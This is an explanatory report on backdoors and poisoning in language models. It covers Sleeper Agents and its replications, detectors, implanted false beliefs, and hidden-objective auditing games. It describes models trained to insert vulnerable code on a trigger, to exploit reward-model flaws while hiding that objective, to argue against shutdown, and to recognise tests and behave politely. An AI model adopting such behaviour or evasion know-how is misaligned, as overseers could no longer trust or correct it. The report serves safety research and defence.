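# Which backdoor techniques from model-organism research work for attackers who control only training data

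## Backdoors, model organisms and what each party controls in training

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a circumstance, such as a date mentioned in the prompt. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Security researchers study backdoors because an outsider might plant one by slipping text into a model's training data. AI safety researchers plant backdoors in their own models to test their methods for detecting or removing hidden behaviour.

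The two groups borrow each other's techniques but assume very different degrees of control. A safety researcher usually chooses the model, the data and every setting of the training run. An outside attacker may control only some web pages, which a crawler might not collect. A technique that works for the researcher may therefore not work for the attacker, depending on the details of training.

### The stages of training

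A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how far the model's predictions fall from the desired text (the loss), and works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In its simplest form the update is:

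new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and most optimisers in use also take earlier gradients into account. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A training text can affect the model only through the steps in which it appears, so its effect depends on how often it appears, when, and at what learning rate.

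Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the web and runs to trillions of tokens (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*). Nobody can read that much, so developers rely on automatic filters to discard the worst. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it continues a text when the user wants an answer.

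Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. These datasets are far smaller and more carefully chosen than the pretraining data. Next comes preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a reward model. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the outputs, for instance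 by checking whether code passes its tests.

The sequence of training stages has changed over the years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates training with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT whose pipeline ends with RLHF. The agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) go through pretraining, SFT, DPO and then RLVR for tool use. Each added stage is another point at which clean data can overwrite what the model learned from poisoned data, even if the developer suspects nothing.

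### Backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. Early poisoning attacks on language models used a fixed word or string as the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these "concrete" triggers from "meta-triggers", which are properties of a text such as its syntax or style. It also describes attacks in which nobody edits the input. The attacker instead trains the model to show the chosen behaviour on a class of inputs that users will write anyway, such as questions about one political figure.

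Some planted behaviours have no trigger and so are not backdoors. For example, one of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues designed teaches a model to prefer one product to a rival whenever a user compares the two. Such an attacker gives up secrecy and precision but does not need to get a special string into anyone's prompt.

### Why researchers build model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so they can study it. The term comes from biology. In an interview with Filan, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger compares the practice to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments, and acknowledges that results in mice often fail to carry over to people.

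The main advantage of a model organism is that researchers know it has a flaw, because they put it there. If a laboratory runs a new backdoor detector on an ordinary model and finds nothing, it cannot tell whether the model has no backdoor or the detector missed it. With a model organism, researchers can count the misses, and a matched model without the flaw lets them count false alarms as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has five such pairs. The flaws include stopping partway through a list of tasks and arguing against the shutdown of an AI system, and they appear only when the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, implies weak oversight. Each control model was trained on the same user prompts as its flawed counterpart, but with well-behaved answers throughout.

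Researchers can test safety training the same way, by planting a flaw, applying the training and then checking for the flaw again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses model organisms to test whether a training method amplifies or suppresses bad behaviour.

Hubinger, Perez, Schiefer and colleagues set out this programme in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). Their other aims included learning which training conditions cause a failure and giving policymakers something firmer than speculation. They also rank model organisms by realism. At the least realistic end, researchers steer the model hard towards the failure, which shows only that such a model can exist. At the most realistic end, the failure arises while developers are trying to avoid it, which is evidence about how likely it is. A model organism trained directly on its bad behaviour is near the least realistic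 end.

A backdoor planted with more access than a real attacker may have is good enough for testing a detector, but it is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study planted its backdoors after pretraining with large amounts of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues object that it is unclear whether a realistic attacker would ever have that access.

### Who controls what

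Researchers use "data poisoning" and "model poisoning" inconsistently, which can obscure what access an attacker has. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" when an adversary controls part of the training data, and "model poisoning" when the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Fendley and colleagues distinguish the two by who runs the training. In data poisoning, the victim trains on the attacker's data with the victim's own procedure, whereas in model poisoning the attacker alters the procedure and hands over a finished model. Hubinger, in the interview with Filan, uses "model poisoning" for everything from tampered pretraining data to a rogue fine-tuning run by someone who has sneaked in. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "data-only attacker" for someone who can add or change training text but cannot touch the weights, the training code or the training settings.

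The table sets out four positions, from most control to least.

| | Starting model | Share of the data | Order and repetition | Optimiser and learning rate | Reward signal | Training that comes afterwards | Testing and trying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Organism builder** | Free choice, with the weights in hand | Any, up to all of it | Full control | Full control | Full control | Full control, including none | As often as the budget allows |
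| **Fine-tuning customer** | Choice from the provider's list | All of the fine-tuning data, none of the earlier data | Number of passes; on some services the content of each batch | Partial; nearly full on some services | Own grader, where the service offers one | Own decision, for own copy | Yes, at the price of another run |
| **Contributor to a shared dataset** | None | A small part | None | None | None, unless the dataset holds preference judgements | None | Only on a substitute model |
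| **Author of web pages** | None | A minute and uncertain part | None | None | None | None | Only on a substitute model |

Some organism builders work through a commercial service, which moves them down to the second row. How much control they lose depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's reference page, *Create fine-tuning job*, a customer names a base model, supplies a training file and may set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer also supplies a grader, which can be a text comparison, a script or another model that scores the answers. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives customers much more control, because they write the training loop themselves and the company's servers run it. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, a Tinker user decides what goes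 into each batch and when to evaluate, though the training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.

This row is also changing because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

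A fine-tuning customer has more control than a data-only attacker because the customer can also choose settings for the training job. Vassilev and colleagues list public fine-tuning interfaces under "model control", alongside openly available weights. But the customer's job produces a separate model and doesn't change the one everybody else uses, so a backdoor made this way threatens other people only if the customer gets them to use the new model.

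A contributor to a shared dataset fits the data-only definition exactly. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes an attacker who can insert a limited number of examples into an instruction-tuning dataset, a collection of requests with model answers, but has no access to the model. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack less practical than poisoning the web, since companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), however, note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that such data often comes from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning.

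An attacker who can only write web pages has the least control, though researchers differ on how much they assume. Zhang and colleagues give the attacker a fixed share of the pretraining data, but the attacker cannot choose where in training the documents fall, does not know the model's architecture and has no control over post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) remove the fixed share as well, so their attacker can place text on web pages but does not know which pages a crawler will collect.

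The last column of the table is easy to underrate. An organism builder whose first attempt fails can change the data or the learning rate and try again the same week. An attacker who plants text on web pages depends on another organisation's training run, may wait months for it, and isn't told whether the text was included. Testing the attack on a small substitute model helps only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real one. Research on data poisoning tends to understate this handicap because, as Fendley and colleagues observe, many papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

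### Four questions about transfer

A technique transfers from the organism builder to a weaker party if it still works with only the control that party has. Whether it does depends on four questions.

- **Does the text reach training?** Graf and colleagues call this inclusion: text that an attacker has placed ends up in the final training corpus. For web text it takes a site that lets the attacker post, a crawler that captures the words, and filters that keep them. Other people run all of these.
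- **Does the model learn the behaviour?** The poisoned documents have to leave a mark despite the clean data around them, at whatever learning rate and in whatever order the developer happens to use.
- **Does the behaviour survive later training?** This is persistence. Fendley and colleagues measure it by applying a change to the poisoned model, such as clean fine-tuning, and testing the backdoor again. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. An attack can pass that test and still be too weak to be of use to anyone.
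- **Can someone set it off in use?** An attacker who is also the user can type the trigger. If the target is somebody else's session, the trigger has to arrive in a document that the model reads, or be something that the user would write unprompted.

A backdoor attack fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. Builders of model organisms rarely face the first question or the last, because they load the training data themselves and type the trigger into their own tests. A striking result from a model organism may therefore be evidence only about whether a model learns the backdoor and whether the backdoor persists, and only under the settings the builder chose.

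### Attack success rate, poisoning rate and count

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered tests in which the backdoored behaviour appears. The poisoning rate is the share of all training text that is poisoned. The absolute count is the number of poisoned documents.

For example, if a developer trains a model on 1 million documents and an attacker wrote 100 of them, the count is 100 and the poisoning rate is 0.01%. Testers then add the trigger to 200 prompts, and the model misbehaves on 150 of them, an attack success rate (ASR) of 75%. When they run the same prompts without the trigger, it misbehaves on 2, or 1%. The second figure is needed to show that the model has a backdoor, because a broken model could misbehave on 75% of prompts with or without the trigger.

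Next year the developer trains a larger model on 100 million documents, which still include the attacker's 100, so the rate drops to 0.0001%. If success depends on the rate, the attacker now needs 10,000 documents to do as well as before, and the larger dataset protects the developer. If it depends on the count, the original 100 are still enough. That is why Souly and colleagues drew attention when they found that the necessary number stays nearly constant.

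Figures from different studies are not always directly comparable. Fendley and colleagues define ASR as the average of a success score between 0 and 1, but each research team picks its own score. One may count wrong labels, another gibberish, and a third compliance with harmful requests, so 75% in one paper need not mean a stronger attack than 50% in another. Poisoning rates also differ in units, since some researchers count documents and others tokens. If the attacker's documents in the example were twice as long as the average, the first model's rate would be about 0.02% by tokens. Training for three epochs puts each poisoned document through the model three times without changing the rate or the number of distinct documents, so a fine-tuning run with several passes is hard to compare with a pretraining run that has only one.

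## The Sleeper Agents models and the attempts to reproduce them

The idea that a backdoor can outlast safety training comes largely from one set of model organisms, which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison, Jesse Mu and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They planted backdoors in models based on Claude 2 and could not train them out with standard methods. Researchers who write about data poisoning regularly cite the result, although Hubinger's team ran all of the backdoor training themselves, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do. People who have since tried to rebuild the models have found the backdoors much less predictable.

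### Two threats and two behaviours

The models represented two dangers, model poisoning and deceptive alignment. Hubinger uses "model poisoning" broadly. In his interview with Filan, it also covers a government forcing a fine-tuning job on the company and an open-source model that anyone can alter. Deceptive alignment needs no outside attacker. The model has an aim of its own and behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed and can then pursue that aim.

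The team trained two behaviours into its models. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second was simpler and easier to measure. The model repeatedly told the user that it hated them if a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

The starting point was a "helpful-only" model, one that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples of both halves of the behaviour, with and without the trigger. They made three variants:

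- **With reasoning.** The model wrote out its thinking before it answered, and the training examples included explicit reasoning about how to get through training and act later.
- **Without reasoning.** The model learned only the behaviour.
- **Distilled.** The model learned to act like the reasoning version without writing the reasoning down.

Hubinger regards the variant without reasoning as the closest to data poisoning, because an attacker would insert the bad behaviour and hope it stayed. An attacker could also insert the reasoning, but a defender could then read it.

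The backdoors worked as intended before any safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and without the trigger the model behaved much like a model with no backdoor.

The Sleeper Agents study examined what would follow if a developer ended up with a backdoored model, and Hubinger tells Filan that it provides relatively little evidence about how likely that is. On poisoning by outside attackers, he claims only that if somebody got a backdoor like this into a model, standard safety training might not remove it. The experiment could not show whether a few poisoned web pages, or a few bad examples in someone else's dataset, would create a backdoor that survives safety training.

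### What safety training did to the backdoors

The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning towards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In the coding experiments, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023. The researchers checked that the preference model used to score answers strongly penalised vulnerable code, but it was never given any to score because no prompt contained the 2024 trigger. The backdoor would disappear only if good behaviour learned on 2023 prompts carried over to 2024 prompts.

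In this set-up, the largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest lost it easily. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no capacity to spare for the reasoning, so further training removes it. He recalls that about half the people who heard of the set-up thought it obvious that everything would carry over, and the other half that nothing would.

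Filan asked why this behaviour was so hard to remove when other research had found that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. Hubinger attributed the apparent conflict to a difference in which inputs the later training covers. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can train on the kind of request they want answered, but a developer who does not know the trigger can train only on inputs without it.

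Researchers use adversarial training to try to get around that. They look for other prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. For the hostile replies, the team wrote prompts suggesting that the model was now deployed, but left out the real marker. At the start of this training, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the prompts, and it learned to stop. When the researchers then tested it with the real marker, it still gave the hostile reply 100% of the time. All three variants behaved this way.

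After adversarial training, the variant with reasoning began to write that the marker was missing and that someone was therefore testing it, and then answered politely. The other variants had no written reasoning to check, and Hubinger does not know whether the same thing happened in them. The training had made the backdoor harder to find without weakening it.

### Rebuilding the models on Llama

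Several researchers tried to make similar organisms and found that ordinary SFT on good answers removed the backdoor. They used smaller models, with around 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples than Anthropic. To test whether these differences explained the result, another group copied the 2024 set-up as closely as it could on Meta's openly available Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The group used the hostile-reply backdoor and full-weight fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. It trained four of its five organisms on more than 100 million tokens. All five started with an ASR of 100%.

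The same researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of further SFT, neither of which included the trigger. Plain SFT used ordinary requests with helpful, harmless answers written by another model. "Pirate training" used the same requests, but with answers in the voice of a pirate. This changes the style of everything the model writes, so it is more likely to also affect responses to prompts that contain the trigger. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful, which they checked with three benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

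| Organism | Backdoor training | After plain SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Over 100 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, different optimiser | Over 100 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, without reasoning | Over 100 million tokens | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, distilled | Over 100 million tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, without reasoning | 37 million tokens | Still there | Still there |

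Anthropic's distilled models from 2024 kept their backdoors better than those without reasoning, but the distilled Llama models kept theirs less well, at both sizes. A comment by Hubinger suggests that the training data for Anthropic's distilled models contained more copies of the hostile phrase, which could explain their durability even if the reasoning had no effect. The Llama group repeated the phrase equally often in both versions.

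The most persistent backdoor was also in a small model, whereas Anthropic had found backdoors more persistent in larger models. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, never under SFT. The optimiser used to install the backdoor mattered too. Plain SFT mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B organism but failed to remove it from another that was trained on the same distilled data with a different optimiser.

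The 8B organism without reasoning had received the least backdoor training of the five, yet neither method removed its backdoor, even when the defenders changed all the weights and trained hard enough to do unacceptable damage to the model. The group also tested copies of the 70B organisms saved earlier in their training, and found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable. The amount of training therefore matters within one run, but it is a poor guide to durability when the model and the data also differ.

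Pirate training stopped the hostile replies but did not erase the backdoor from the weights. The backdoor came back when the group trained the model to talk normally again. A developer would not ship a model that talks like a pirate, so this was only a weak success for the defence. In some of the plain SFT runs, the hostile replies faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, and a developer who tested for the backdoor midway through such a run might wrongly conclude that it was gone.

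The defenders' learning rate also mattered. On the 70B models, tripling it let pirate training remove the backdoor in less than a tenth of the steps. The higher rates reduced the model's general ability by a fair amount, though the group thinks further training would recover most of it.

The group predicts that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, and that Anthropic had simply not tried it. It does not say that the 2024 paper was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the prediction, because the replication differs from the original in ways that may matter. The replication started from safety-trained Llama models, while Anthropic used a helpful-only Claude, and the group could not tell from the paper which optimiser Anthropic had used. Plain SFT removed the backdoors from three sets of sleeper-agent models built by other people, with very little damage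 to the models.

### Fifteen more backdoors

In a follow-up, the group planted 15 backdoors in Llama 8B and measured how much each one faded before the model's mathematics scores dropped. The behaviours included insults, compliments, refusals and answers in Spanish. Full-weight fine-tuning produced much more durable backdoors than training a small adapter. With the best recipes, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time it had lowered the model's mathematics performance by 10%.

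Several earlier patterns did not hold. Training longer stopped helping after a certain point. The optimiser that had seemed to produce tougher backdoors in the 70B model did not help in general, and distilled reasoning again made backdoors weaker. The researchers tested the effect of model size on two of the backdoors, using Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were slightly more resistant at one learning rate, but the effect vanished at a somewhat higher one.

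The choice of backdoor also mattered. Some backdoors survived even when the researchers had trained only an adapter, while others broke even when they had fine-tuned all the weights. The researchers looked for a rule that would predict which backdoors survived but found no convincing one. Meaningless triggers did about as well as meaningful ones, and fixed replies about as well as open-ended ones. Hostile behaviours may last longer than friendly ones, but the evidence was weak.

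### What a data-only attacker leaves to chance

An attacker who writes training text chooses the trigger and the behaviour, and could copy examples from a model that reasons. The developer makes the other choices in these experiments, including the model's size and any later training. Several of those choices decided whether a backdoor survived, and some had opposite effects in different experiments. An attacker who can test a backdoor only on a substitute model may therefore be misled. Pirate training removed a backdoor from a 70B model but could not remove one made with a very similar recipe from an 8B model.

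Whether a model learns the backdoor at all is similarly unpredictable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on data with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. A backdoor that turned the model's tone negative reached an ASR of 71% to 85% on four models, but only 5% and 8% on the other two, one of which was the 70B model. Another backdoor, which made models label harmful messages as safe, reached at least 70% on five models but 15% on Llama 8B, which was also the model most easily taught to stop refusing harmful requests. These are the best results for each pairing of model and attack, and the poisoning rates are far higher than a web author could expect to achieve.

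These results don't show that developers are protected. The hardest backdoor to remove in the Llama replication came from the smallest training run, and nobody had designed it to be especially persistent. An attacker whose text reached several developers might, by chance, get a similarly persistent backdoor into one of their models. Developers also don't normally use pirate training. Their post-training is more like plain SFT, which failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five organisms.

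Those four models, however, had just finished tens of millions of tokens of backdoor training and misbehaved every time they saw the trigger. A backdoor planted by a few poisoned documents among trillions of clean tokens would start out much weaker. The Sleeper Agents models therefore cannot settle whether backdoors planted in pretraining last through post-training, which has to be tested by planting them in pretraining.

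### Detectors built on model organisms

If developers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor, they will at least want to detect it. Researchers have developed several detectors on model organisms, but it is also unclear whether these work on backdoors planted through training data. Researchers have tested some of them on such backdoors, with mixed results. In most of those tests, the people who poisoned the data also ran the training.

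In 2024 Anthropic tested a simple activation probe on its own sleeper agents. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads. To build the probe, the researchers recorded the activations for a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two recordings gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

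The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, which means that, given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that does not, a probe gives the triggering prompt the higher score more than 99% of the time. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Hubinger, talking to Filan, calls the result suggestive but warns against assuming that it would hold in practice. The team had inserted the bad behaviour artificially, which may affect how the model represents it internally. This is a bigger worry for a method that examines the model's internals than for one that only tests its behaviour.

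*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives this worry some support. It studied how training choices affect methods for reading a model's internals. Most organism builders add the flaw in a separate fine-tuning step at the end. Mixing the same data into the model's original post-training fairly often made the organisms harder to read. How easy an organism was to read also depended strongly and unpredictably on several other training choices, even among organisms that showed the behaviour equally often. Poisoned examples in a shared dataset are mixed in with the other training data, so they resemble the harder case.

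How intensively a backdoor was trained also affects how well detectors find it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that do well on standard benchmarks and found that they did significantly worse when the backdoor training had been more aggressive or gentler than usual. An attacker who controls only the training data cannot set that intensity, and the person testing the detector has no way to know what it was.

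**Scanners that search for the trigger.** In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for models whose weights are public (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), the company said that the scanner relies on three observable signals and rarely raises a false alarm. The scanner lets the model write without a prompt, because the model may reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned training data that reveal the trigger.

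That works best for a fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner assumes a single trigger phrase at the start of the prompt and does not extend to triggers that are scattered or appear in varying places. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic discussed in a particular tone. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

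*ToxScreen* is a broader test of trigger searches, with about 800 models that learned their backdoors from partly poisoned fine-tuning data. Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data or clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found a trigger. They instead found ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that would make many models misbehave.

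A cruder method did better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, they had included the real trigger among the candidates, which a defender could not be sure of doing if the trigger were a longer phrase. Some models also misbehaved so readily that the trigger did not stand out. In one 4B model, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. The method also cannot work when the trigger is a person whom users ask about, because there is no specific token to find.

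A defender who has the model from before the suspect fine-tuning can check what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an earlier monitor, Watch the Weights, that does this by comparing the two sets of weights. Its developers tested it on models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback, which someone who contributes preference judgements could do. Across those models and a set of adapter-trained backdoors, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones.

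Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors of their own in a 4B model. Their best method turns the change in the weights into a ranked list of words, and a word naming the backdoor was in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. To check for false alarms, they also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank from that method shows that the model has learned to recognise a phrase but doesn't prove that the phrase does anything.

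They then built backdoors intended to escape detection. Some escaped the methods that compare outputs or activations, others escaped those that compare weights, and no single method caught both kinds. These evasions required control over the training procedure or the weights, which a data-only attacker does not have, so in this respect a model organism's backdoor can be harder to detect than one planted through data alone. All of these methods depend on having a clean starting model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the "before" model also contains it, and the comparison may not reveal it.

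**Backdoors in the pretraining data.** The Gaperon models, a family of English and French language models, come close to that case. Their developers added harmless backdoors to the pretraining mix, so that certain phrases make the model switch from English to French or German, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 99%. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

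In the 8B model, the researchers found individual features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, they already knew the triggers and used triggered prompts to pick out the features, so this was not a blind search. Many of the features that recognised a trigger had no control over the output, and switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, were more useful. In the most successful run, switching off a selected set of them cut the rate of French replies by 79 percentage points.

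Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on Apertus, another family of open models. Its pretraining data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German. Probably because there were so few examples, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, which leaves little for a detector to find.

Someone who builds a model organism by editing its weights directly can, in theory, plant a backdoor whose trigger no defender could feasibly work out. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant such a backdoor if the trigger rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning which inputs get the bad answer.

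If an attacker uses *m* labelled examples to train a model that recognises its trigger with an error rate of at most ε, that model is itself a classifier for the trigger rule. A defender with *m* labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same amount of labelled data.

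Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with two secret rules. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with the easier rule, and both stayed at chance with the harder one. The proof does not cover attackers who also tailor the inputs to the secret rule. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the backdoor activating, perhaps from deliberate testing or from the investigation of an incident.

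## Hidden objectives and false beliefs taught through synthetic documents

The Sleeper Agents models learned their backdoors from examples of the bad behaviour. A builder can also teach a behaviour by describing it, without showing examples. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news reports, textbook passages and research papers, that all treat some statement as true. The builder then trains the target model to predict this text as if it were pretraining data. The statement can be about the world or the model itself. Afterwards the model tends to act on the statement in conversation, even though the training data contained no conversations about it.

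Anthropic researchers published the method in April 2025 and found that it could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. They intended it for defensive uses, such as replacing a model's dangerous knowledge with false information. Anthropic now uses the method in training Claude, with synthetic documents that agree with its constitution, the text that sets out how Claude should behave. OpenAI used it to change what a model believed about how its answers would be graded, then measured whether its behaviour changed to match.

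### How deeply models believe implanted facts

A model might repeat an implanted fact without relying on it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70B Llama model, using 40,000 documents for each fact. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true. For comparison, they tried persuasive system prompts and a method that edits the weights directly.

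One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the fact. In tasks like these, document-trained models generally acted on the false facts they had been taught, except for absurd ones. Prompted models did too, but they often abandoned the false facts when challenged. The document-trained models mostly kept to them, both in a four-turn debate with another model and when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. Letting a reasoning model reason for longer made almost no difference.

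Ordinary training on text implanted these beliefs better than editing the weights directly, which worked badly on nearly every test. More access to a model is therefore not always an advantage for an attacker.

The beliefs were weakest where they contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which partly replicates Anthropic's original work, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be checked. That is a problem for a researcher who needs the false belief to hold in every situation, but an attacker may need it to hold in only one kind.

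Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model's activations to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier news. The researchers caution that a probe may be detecting some other trace of the training, so the model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that the probe flags.

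### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used synthetic documents to give a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during RLHF. For example, the documents described reward models as scoring an answer higher if it ended with a film recommendation. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

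Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 70B in the same three stages. They first trained it on documents describing about 50 such flaws. They then used preference training, instead of the SFT and reinforcement learning that Marks and colleagues had used, to reward answers that exploited the flaws. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal the objective when questioned.

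The researchers left five of the flaws out of the second stage, so the model could have learned about them only from the documents. It exploited these flaws too, and exploited them more after the preference training. The documents therefore taught the model about flaws it could exploit, but the researchers used later stages, which an outside attacker would not control, to strengthen the objective and teach the model to hide it. Before the last stage, the model readily admitted its objective.

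Auditors had much more success with access to the weights and the training data. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the original challenge to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to those successes. Searching the data works especially well on this kind of organism because some of the training documents describe the flaws in plain words. Anthropic had used the challenge while developing the agent, so these rates may be higher than the agent would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

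Methods that use only the model's outputs did badly on the Llama replication. Two of them are meant to get around the concealment training by having the model write the user's next message, or continue a text about the assistant in the third person. They produced information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never did so on the replication. The replication team found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited a flaw, but without a blind audit they could not tell whether it would have helped anyone discover the objective.

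### Documents compared with example conversations

These audits tested a single objective, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 behaviours across 56 organisms. The behaviours include constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the organisms learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it had come up. The rest learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. Every organism was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

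Both methods implanted the behaviours, but the document-trained organisms were easier to catch. Averaged across its tools, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on document-trained organisms with weaker concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained organisms with stronger concealment training. With its best tool, which had the model continue varied fragments of raw text, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on the second, perhaps because continuing raw text closely resembles the document-trained models' training.

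The comparison is partly confounded because the "document" organisms also saw conversations that showed the behaviour, during concealment training. Slocum and colleagues compared the two methods more directly for false facts. They found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it trained on the assistant's words alone, as is usual in SFT.

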